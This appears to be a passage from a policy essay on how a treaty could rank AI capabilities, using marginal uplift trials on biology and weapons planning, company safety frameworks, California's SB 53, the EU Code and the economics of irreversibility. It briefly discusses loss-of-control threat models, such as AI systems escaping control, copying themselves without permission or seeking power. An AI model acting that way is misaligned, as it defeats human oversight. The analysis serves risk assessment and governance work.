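Textbooks already explain how a virus enters a cell, so a model that explains it again adds little to anyone's ability to cause harm. Marginal uplift measures what a model does add. An assessor picks an actor and a harmful task, then compares the actor's chance of success with the model (p₁) and without it (p₀):

uplift = p₁ − p₀

The value of p₀ depends on the baseline, which means the tools and knowledge the assessor assumes the actor would have without the model. If the model could also make the harm larger, the assessor multiplies each chance by the size of the harm that goes with it before subtracting.

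Ranking capabilities by marginal uplift seems to avoid the sorting problem because the formula doesn't include permitted use. The chemical rule put code generation in the lightest tier because so many people rely on it. An uplift rule would also put everyday programming there, but for the better reason that a criminal could find the same script with a search engine. A skill that gave that criminal a new way into a hospital's network would go in a strict tier, however many honest programmers used it. The numbers below are invented.

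| Actor and task | p₀ | p₁ | Uplift | Ratio p₁/p₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A petty criminal writes a script that scans a network | 95% | 96% | 1 point | 1.01 |
| A would-be poisoner learns how a known toxin works | 99% | 99% | 0 points | 1 |
| A petty criminal breaks into a hospital's network | 5% | 35% | 30 points | 7 |
| A trained biologist makes a virus spread more easily | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 points | 20 |

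The two ordinary skills drop out of the ranking. The break-in ranks above the virus if the assessor reports uplift in percentage points, but below it if the assessor reports a ratio. Percentage points are a better guide to extra harm, since twenty times a tiny chance may still be small. Researchers often report ratios, though, because a trial can show that one group did twice as well as another without showing how often real attackers would succeed.

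The number of people who might try also matters. If a model raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points for each of 1,000 novices, and each tries once, the expected number of successful attacks rises by one. If it raises the chance by 20 percentage points for each of ten experts, the expected number rises by two. A treaty based only on uplift to novices could therefore miss the larger danger.

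### Marginal risk in research and company policy

Much of the early discussion concerned open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. A language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. The paper proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and older technology already pose.

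Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. Analysts name the threat and the people behind it, describe the existing risk, and describe the existing defences. They then give evidence of the risk that open models add, consider how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found that only one covered all six.

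They also rated the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws as low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They rated the risk from fake sexual images as considerable, because open models let people without special skills make such images of a specific person. Both kinds of model have many harmless uses, so a ranking based on popularity would not have separated them.

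The finding on software flaws is now dated, because an uplift rating applies only to the models and defences that existed when it was made. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. By November 2026, as described earlier, British officials were seeing attackers combine cheap open-weight models with professional hacking software.

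Companies have built similar comparisons into their own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for tracking a capability. One is that the possible harm must be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, before the public release of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons again uses 2021 as the baseline. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with unlimited access to 2021 tools. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing the model. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is instead the output of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024.

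Meta's test is narrower. Its February 2025 policy, quoted in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), sets thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model reaches the critical level only if the catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model". Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this in practice. Read literally, the test has a serious gap. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, an attacker who loses access to one can use the other, so neither model reaches the critical level.

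### What the trials found

Researchers measure uplift directly by giving one group an AI model, restricting another to the internet, and setting both the same task. In an early study, RAND, the American research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model from summer 2023 and some without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Kapoor and colleagues cite the RAND study and one by OpenAI as finding that models added little to what people could learn online.

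Those results are out of date because later models did better. In 2025 Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues list an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, although the company said it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them.

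Planning an attack is much easier than making a virus. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether such help would let a novice do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't, according to a researcher's account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The research group Active Site tested this in a laboratory in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers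 blocked AI tools on their devices.

Participants worked with a harmless virus on separate tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. To pass the main test, they had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. Four people with AI did all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), so the trial found no sign of uplift on its main measure.

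The results for individual steps were less reassuring. In the AI group 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a small disadvantage to a large advantage.

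The trial was too small to settle the question, because far fewer people succeeded than experts and skilled forecasters had predicted. They had expected success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to solve them. Average accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to over 17 per cent with it, so the AI users were right roughly three and a half times as often. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the chance of success divided by the chance of failure in each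 group. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets of problems where the researchers could compare them.

The largest of these trials tested an unreleased model for Amazon. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with limited training and asked them to write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some had the model from the start, some never had it, and others wrote a plan without it, then used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

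The team decided in advance that uplift would count as "material" only if, on at least one measure of quality, the model improved both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10 per cent of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet experts rated 19 to 69 per cent of the AI-assisted plans, depending on the type of weapon, as containing expert-level instruction. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without improving people's plans much over what they could produce with a search engine. Amazon added safeguards for the radiological case, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

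| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, models from 2023 | 15 teams | Biological attack plan | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Not listed | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times the baseline |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | About 17% correct, against 5% |
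| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Four kinds of attack plan | Material uplift for radiological plans only |

### How well paper results predict the laboratory

In Hong's and Zhang's studies, AI users did about 3.4 times as well on computer problems but only about 1.4 times as well on a typical laboratory task. Both teams used some of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the quality of the AI probably doesn't explain most of the difference. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks differed, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

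The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing rather than reading. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans put some of the blame on the models instead. They went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. People first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, so poor laboratory skills looked like the main obstacle.

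But many of those 56 had asked for several pieces, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the rate the original figures implied. The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

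This weakens the argument that the difficulty of laboratory work will always protect us from novices with AI. It doesn't show that a novice with a 2026 model would succeed, because better advice might only get more people as far as the next obstacle. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

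Written plans can show whether a model helps with the thinking, but are a poor guide to how much it raises the chance of an attack. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans in their study, so the experts' feasibility scores were predictions. A laboratory trial is more realistic, but participants in Active Site's trial didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

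Even a large effect in the laboratory may not carry over in full to the outside world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is only a judgement, but it is a reason not to treat a trial's uplift ratio as the increase in risk.

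### How the baseline drifts

All of these trials compared people with AI to people without it. A company could instead compare its new model with last year's, which can completely change the result.

Suppose a certain kind of attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success without AI, and each new model raises that chance by 2 percentage points. Suppose also that a treaty allows any release that adds less than 5 points.

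| Release | Chance of success | Added since the last release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | – | – |
| 1st | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2nd | 5% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3rd | 7% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 10th | 21% | 2 points | 20 points |

All ten models pass if each is compared with the previous release, even though together they have raised the risk by 20 points. The third model fails if the comparison is with the starting point instead. A developer whose next model would add 8 points could also get around a baseline that moves with each release by releasing four versions that add 2 points each.

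European transport regulators avoid this drift by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one, a principle that Williams and colleagues cite. This standard suits railways, where engineers can make the next train safer than the last. It would be very demanding for AI, because a model that is better at biology will usually be somewhat more useful to an attacker too, unless the developer improves the safeguards to match.

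A fixed baseline such as 2021 prevents the drift, but once one model has passed the threshold, nearly every later model of similar ability will pass it too. All frontier models would then be in the top tier, and the ranking would no longer distinguish between them. That ranking may describe the danger accurately, but it brings back the problem of how to treat models that millions of people use.

A fixed baseline also gets harder to recreate over time. Active Site had to block AI sites and the AI summaries in search results, and four people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI to help them study. By 2030, it may be hard to recruit adults who haven't learned some of what they know from AI.

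Even within a single study, uplift can disappear when the baseline changes. For one set of problems, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, and the average score was 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. They made mistakes in running this part of the study, so the figures are less reliable, but they think that supplying the paper removed much of AI's advantage. When the control group already has the best source, the measured uplift excludes any help AI gives in finding it.

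### Comparing a model with its competitors

A company can also use a rival's model as the baseline. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, studied the safety policies of 13 organisations in October 2025. At least six of the organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, directly or indirectly, to risk compared with competitors' models.

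Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic also promised to press the US government for regulation in that case. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

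Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible idea in general but object to this version of it. A company would have to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, but companies struggle to judge even their own models and safeguards. It would also have to show that weakening its safeguards makes no real difference, which might be false if criminals haven't heard of the rival's model, find it hard to switch, or can do more with two models than with one.

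The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault puts more people at risk. If two autonomous systems each had an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be 1.99 per cent, almost double the chance for a single system.

Reflection AI, an American developer, used this kind of baseline when it released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This means that Beam does not materially add to the threat from similar open-weight models, such as its Chinese rival Kimi K3. The rating helps someone decide whether to publish Beam, but it is little help in estimating how much risk open-weight models have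 added since 2021. The next developer can also include Beam in its own baseline.

There is still a good case for comparing a model with what is already available. If an equally capable model is free to download, refusing to release another one deprives legitimate users of some benefit and hardly slows an attacker. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning for abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, and reserves the strictest checks for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models. But it adds that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, because users can later train the model further and weaken its protections. It also notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with any baseline.

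Total risk is also very hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence. Researchers can at least measure the difference between two groups of people in a trial.

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects the whole approach as a way of excusing dangerous behaviour. He imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each month. Its conduct would not become acceptable because another laboratory was just as careless. There are also only about three to ten frontier developers, so dividing the total risk equally makes each responsible for between a tenth and a third of it. Krueger argues that if the total is unacceptable, a share that large probably is too. He concedes that equal division is too simple, because the developers' risks overlap and are likely to have common causes.

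Krueger's strongest point is that a company asking what difference its own model makes takes everyone else's behaviour as given, whereas a treaty is meant to change everyone's behaviour at once. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and access to either raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 21 per cent. If only one company withdraws its model, the chance stays at 21 per cent, so each can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero. If both withdraw, the chance falls to 1 per cent.

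Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold every owner liable.

Treaty negotiators should therefore compare a world in which all members follow the rule with one in which none do. This removes most of the problem with Meta's test, because the rule would apply to every model that enables the attack, even if other models enable it too. But no treaty can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so negotiators should include those models in the baseline when they estimate what a new restriction would achieve.

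### What a treaty would need

A treaty that ranked capabilities by uplift would need a trial that different laboratories could repeat. For example, it might put a model in the top tier if the model raised the chance of completing a set laboratory task by more than 5 percentage points. The treaty would have to specify who attempts the task (perhaps people with one university course in biology), how much time and money they have, and which tools the model is compared with, as of a fixed date.

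Negotiators could borrow some of this from existing trials. Gupta and colleagues set a maximum level of education for each type of weapon and a minimum for every type except nuclear. They also gave the imaginary attacker a budget of $7,500 in three of their four scenarios. For the date, it would probably be best to use two. Comparison with a fixed date, such as the end of 2021, would measure the total risk AI has added and would decide the tier. A second comparison, with models already available to the public, would show whether restricting the new model would still help.

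The trial is the hardest part to provide. Active Site's trial took eight weeks, and the results came out about six months after it ended. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while it was running. It also had too few participants to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. By the usual statistical formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

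Running such a trial for every new model would be unrealistic. A treaty body could give each model a cheaper computer test and hold a laboratory trial every year or two to check how well the test predicts real performance. It could also ask a new model the questions that novices asked in earlier trials and have experts mark the answers. With a fixed baseline, testers might be able to reuse an earlier control group's results, as long as new recruits had similar backgrounds.

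The body should also test the model working alone. Zhang and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so a trial with people can underestimate what a more skilful user would get from the same model. The gap could grow as agents do more of the work, since a user who hands over the task needs very little skill.

Uplift works less well as a measure for cyberattacks. A professional team could probably have broken into a network like Zero Energy, the British test network described earlier, without AI. For such a team, AI would mostly make the attack cheaper and faster, which a simple pass rate wouldn't show. OpenAI's "net new" test works better here because it covers harms that weren't previously possible at a given scale or cost.

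The measure is least useful for autonomy. When an agent wipes a company's records by mistake, there is no attacker whose chances the model could have improved. An assessor could compare the agent's accident rate with a human employee's, but that would measure reliability.

### What uplift leaves out

Marginal uplift measures how much a capability adds to harm, but not how much benefit it provides. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against its marginal risk. Two capabilities could each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, with one used daily by millions of programmers and the other by a dozen virologists. Ranking by uplift would put them in the same tier, although banning the first would do far more damage. In the calculation used earlier for narrow rules, an uplift trial helps estimate the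 harm from misuse, M, but not the value of legitimate use, B.

The same kind of trial could measure both the benefits and the dangers of a capability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the word "uplift" for beneficial gains as well as dangerous ones, and whether a gain is good or bad depends on who benefits and what they want to do. The novices in Massachusetts who learned to grow human cells faster with AI were practising a skill that cancer researchers use every day. Negotiators could ask for a second trial of each listed capability, in which nurses, programmers or laboratory trainees do their ordinary work with and without it. They would then have figures for both benefit and risk, but would still have to decide how many hours of saved work justify a small increase in the chance of an epidemic.

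## Do severity and irreversibility rank capabilities better?

If one model doubles the chance that somebody defaces a company's website and another doubles the chance that somebody starts an epidemic, their uplift is the same as a ratio, but no government would treat them alike. Ranking by severity starts with the size of the harm, usually measured in deaths, injuries or money.

One capability can lead to harms of very different sizes, so assessors normally rank it by its worst credible harm. They list the paths by which it could hurt people, discard the far-fetched ones and take the worst of the rest:

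severity = the largest harm on any credible path

Likelihood matters only for deciding whether a path to harm is credible. The formula doesn't include permitted use, so a capability doesn't rank lower for being widely used.

### Thresholds for severe harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks capabilities that could cause "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

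California set a much lower threshold in SB 53, its September 2025 law on frontier models. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit such risks.

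The European Union has a code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) that companies can sign. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the European market and can spread at scale. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money. The Code also lists contributing characteristics, such as harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse".

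| | OpenAI | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or badly hurt | Thousands | More than 50 | No number |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars | More than $1 billion | No number |
| Areas covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks without human oversight, loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
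| Role of irreversibility | Harm must be immediate or beyond remedy | Not in the definition | A contributing characteristic |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is at least 40 times California's for the number of people and 200 times for the amount of money. Both thresholds are matters of judgement. An earlier draft of SB 53, summarised in a California Assembly committee analysis, required more than 100 casualties. OpenAI now uses both thresholds, because its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European rules, adopts California's figures.

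The details of a definition can matter more than its numbers. SB 53 counts only single incidents, so a thousand separate thefts of $5 million each, $5 billion in total, would not qualify. It also counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A model that gave a criminal gang the tools for a $2 billion attack might therefore not qualify, whereas the EU Code explicitly includes making such attacks easier for people. SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't claim this exclusion just because a rival's model provides the same information.

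The EU Code also reverses the Chemical Weapons Convention's approach to legitimate use. Under the Convention, large-scale commercial production favours a lighter schedule, but the Code lists the number of users as a possible source of risk. That number is relevant to faults and accidents, since a defect in a popular model affects more people, but it is less useful for judging the risk of deliberate attacks, where one skilled user may matter more than a million ordinary ones.

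These documents use severity to decide which capabilities to list, but none uses it to separate one tier from the next. OpenAI's "High" level covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and its "Critical" level covers those that could open a new route with no ready precedent. Both levels involve severe harm, so they differ mainly in whether the route to it is new. SB 53 and the EU Code have companies set their own tiers or thresholds.

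### Red lines

A red line is a ban on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, urged governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

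The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line but gives examples. Some concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what an AI system can do, such as bans on the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure and on the deployment of systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction".

If the word "facilitate" covers any help at all, the ban applies to every frontier model and arguably to search engines. A red line is in effect a tier whose only rule is prohibition, so an overly broad description does more damage there than in a tier that requires only testing.

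*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that negotiators could define a red line by first describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This should work fairly well for a ban on systems copying themselves without permission, because copying is an identifiable action. It would be harder to apply to a ban on "power-seeking", since an agent that asks for more computing power may only be trying to finish its task.

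### Three things called irreversible

People use "irreversible" for three different problems. An irreparable harm is one that nobody can undo, such as a death. A fast harm happens before anyone can interrupt it, even if people can repair the damage later. An irrevocable release is one that the developer cannot take back, such as publishing a model's weights.

| Example | Can people repair the harm? | Is there time to interrupt it? | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
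|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model helps someone spread a deadly virus | No | Partly, through quarantine and vaccines | Yes |
| A hosted agent deletes company records that have a backup | Yes | No | Yes |
| An open-weight model writes scam emails | Partly, through refunds | Often | No |

OpenAI combines speed and irreversibility in one criterion. It tracks a capability only if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", so an instantaneous harm meets this criterion even if people could later repair it. The EU Code lists speed and difficulty of reversal separately, and includes a developer's release strategy among the sources of risk.

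The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents show why the distinction matters. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, but ten days to report a death, which is more irreversible. The shorter deadline makes sense if it is meant to help officials respond quickly, because a failing power grid can cause further damage while they wait for the report.

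Each problem also needs a different remedy. Irreparable harm has to be prevented, since compensation comes too late. For fast harm, developers can build in automatic limits, such as a delay before an agent deletes anything. When a release can't be revoked, developers need to test thoroughly before publication.

How quickly a capability could cause harm, and whether that harm could be repaired, can help rank the capability. Whether a release can be reversed depends on the developer's choice. A developer can host a model this year and publish the same model, with the same knowledge of biology, next year. A treaty could therefore attach stricter duties to publication without moving any capability to another tier.

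Even irreversibility is a matter of degree. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. People can restore a damaged forest if they are willing to pay enough, so the useful question is how much reversal would cost. Sunstein adds that permanence alone doesn't justify precaution, since some permanent losses, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, need no special policy to prevent them.

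### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have a more precise argument for giving irreversible decisions extra weight, which goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their example, as Sunstein recounts it, officials must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If they preserve it, they can still allow logging if they later learn that it would have been better, but if they clear it, they can't undo the decision when they learn more.

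The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication would bring a benefit of 10 a year. There is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and a dangerous model with public weights would cause harm of 70 in the second year. By the start of that year, testers will know whether the model is dangerous. The numbers are invented, and the example ignores discounting.

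| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 (expected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | 10 | 10 − (0.2 × 70) = −4 | 6 |
| Wait, then publish only if the model is safe | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Publish now, with the power to withdraw | 10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 18 |

An official who compared only "now" with "never" would publish, because 6 is more than 0. Waiting is better than both, because it avoids the dangerous case and gives up only one year of benefits. The last row isn't possible with open weights, but it resembles a hosted release, which the developer can end. The gap between 18 and 8 is the value lost here because nobody can recall published weights.

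In Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the option value is the gain from choosing after the uncertainty is resolved instead of before:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the second-year results of publishing and not publishing, and E means the expected value. Someone who knows whether the model is dangerous can expect 8 in the second year. Someone who doesn't know would compare −4 with 0 and choose 0, so the option value is 8. The option value can never be negative, because someone with more information can always make the same choice they would have made without it.

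A positive option value doesn't always justify waiting. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that waiting is justified only if its benefits exceed the value of acting now. These benefits include the value of what the decision-maker learns and any value in acting later without new information, which is zero in this example. If publication brought 15 in the first year instead of 10, publishing now would be worth 11 and waiting would still be worth 8.

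Waiting also achieves nothing here without new information, because an official would face the same choice a year later, with an expected result of −4 from publishing. A treaty that delays the release of open weights should therefore require tests during the delay. Active Site's laboratory trial took about eight months from start to published results, so a year could be long enough to produce useful evidence.

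### Precaution and its costs

Sunstein turns the argument into an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who face a serious, irreversible loss of unknown size or likelihood should be willing to give something up to keep their options open. How much depends on the case.

He also describes a second meaning of irreversibility, the loss of something unique that money can't replace, such as a species of tiger. Many people would say the same of human control over AI. This is a reason not to convert every severity threshold into dollars, but it doesn't determine how strict a rule should be.

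Critics reply that restriction can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein himself acknowledges that cutting fossil fuel use can increase reliance on nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own. Companies also can't recover money they have spent on specialised equipment to meet a rule. If an AI capability is restricted, a patient may die because a drug was discovered too late, or a hospital may be attacked because its security team lacked a tool that would have found the flaw the attackers used.

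Those losses belong in the calculation, and in the example they reduce the advantage of waiting. But a developer can't take back weights it has published, while a government can lift a delay a month later, even though it can't bring back anyone who died in the meantime. This difference favours short, reviewable delays, but gives much less support to a permanent ban.

Some writers favour a stricter rule called maximin, under which officials choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology suited to this rule. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", because it is likely to reduce well-being. He makes exceptions, for instance when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

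The publishing example shows what is wrong with maximin. The worst result of publishing now is 10 + 10 − 70 = −50, while waiting and never publishing each have a worst result of 0. Maximin therefore ranks publishing now last but can't distinguish a one-year delay from a permanent ban. The ranking would be the same if the chance of danger were one in a billion instead of one in five. Maximin is more attractive when nobody can estimate the chances, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* names AI as a possible case, but researchers who can test a model usually know something about its risks.

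### Biology knowledge, code generation and autonomy

Severity gives a more sensible order than popularity does for two of the three running examples.

| | Worst credible harm | Can people repair it? | Time to interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | A new pathogen kills millions | No | Days or weeks, but it spreads by itself |
| Code generation | An attack disables military or industrial systems | Often, except for deaths and leaked secrets | Minutes to hours |
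| Autonomy | People lose control of a capable system | Unclear | Possibly very little |

Biology knowledge ranks first by severity and irreversibility. OpenAI estimates that spreading the ability to create a new agent comparable to the most dangerous known ones could cause millions of deaths. There might be time to contain an outbreak, but an epidemic continues after the attacker has stopped. The high rating applies only to the small part of biology that could help someone create such an agent, so negotiators would still need to define that part narrowly.

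Code generation probably ranks lower for irreparable harm and higher for speed. A company can rebuild its computers from backups, but nobody can make a stolen secret private again. Based on the British network test described earlier, defenders might have only a few hours to respond. The worst case also depends on the target. Breaking into an online shop and shutting down a power grid may require similar skills, but only the grid attack is likely to approach OpenAI's threshold.

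Severity is much less useful for ranking autonomy, because the harm depends on what else the system can do. An agent that books travel without supervision might waste some money, whereas one that can also break into hardened networks could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI keeps long-range autonomy in a separate category for further research. If a model is also at the High or Critical level for weapons, cyberattacks or self-improvement, the company requires a report on its safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. In OpenAI's newer framework, most loss-of-control tiers are still "exploratory".

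Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but this doesn't change the order of the three capabilities, since publication releases every capability in the model at once. It does make the most severe one more important, because developers can't publish a model's programming skill and keep its biology knowledge on their own servers.

### Would every frontier model end up in the top tier?

Because a general-purpose model can help with almost any task, it can also contribute to almost any disaster. It might design part of a weapon or only translate messages between the people building it. A model's severity rating depends on the worst harm it could contribute to, so a new ability can raise the rating but never lower it. With enough imagination, an assessor can find a way for every frontier model to contribute to a catastrophe, which would put them all in the top tier. The ranking would not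 help inspectors decide which model to examine first, and millions of ordinary users would face the top tier's restrictions.

Uncertainty about what a model can do adds to the problem. OpenAI regards the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, because users may later find ways to get more from it. The company has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. This caution is sensible for one company, but if every developer did the same, the top tier would fill with models that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

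Some supporters of red lines accept very strict rules. The article on the OECD site would require developers to prove that their systems will stay within the limits, and concludes that for many current language models they "probably" can't. It compares this requirement to nuclear power, where an operator must show, before starting a plant, that a serious failure is extremely unlikely. The comparison is persuasive for a few extreme dangers, but a nuclear regulator deals with a limited number of plants built for one purpose. A rule that current models can't meet would also stop their harmless uses.

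The best reply to the objection is that assessors must specify a plausible path to severe harm. OpenAI requires an identifiable "causal pathway" to such harm. SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to "foreseeable and material" risks. Companies that sign the EU Code must model step by step how a risk could arise. These requirements rule out vague claims that a model might help a terrorist.

A specified path, also called a threat model, sets out the attacker, the target, the steps and what the AI contributes to each one. Testers can then check the steps. If the AI fails at a step that the attacker can't complete in any other way, that path is no reason to put the AI in the top tier. A translation tool that adds nothing to a weapons programme would be removed from the tier.

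The EU Code also lets a company skip parts of the assessment, including outside testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests, within a small margin, and have no materially different path to harm.

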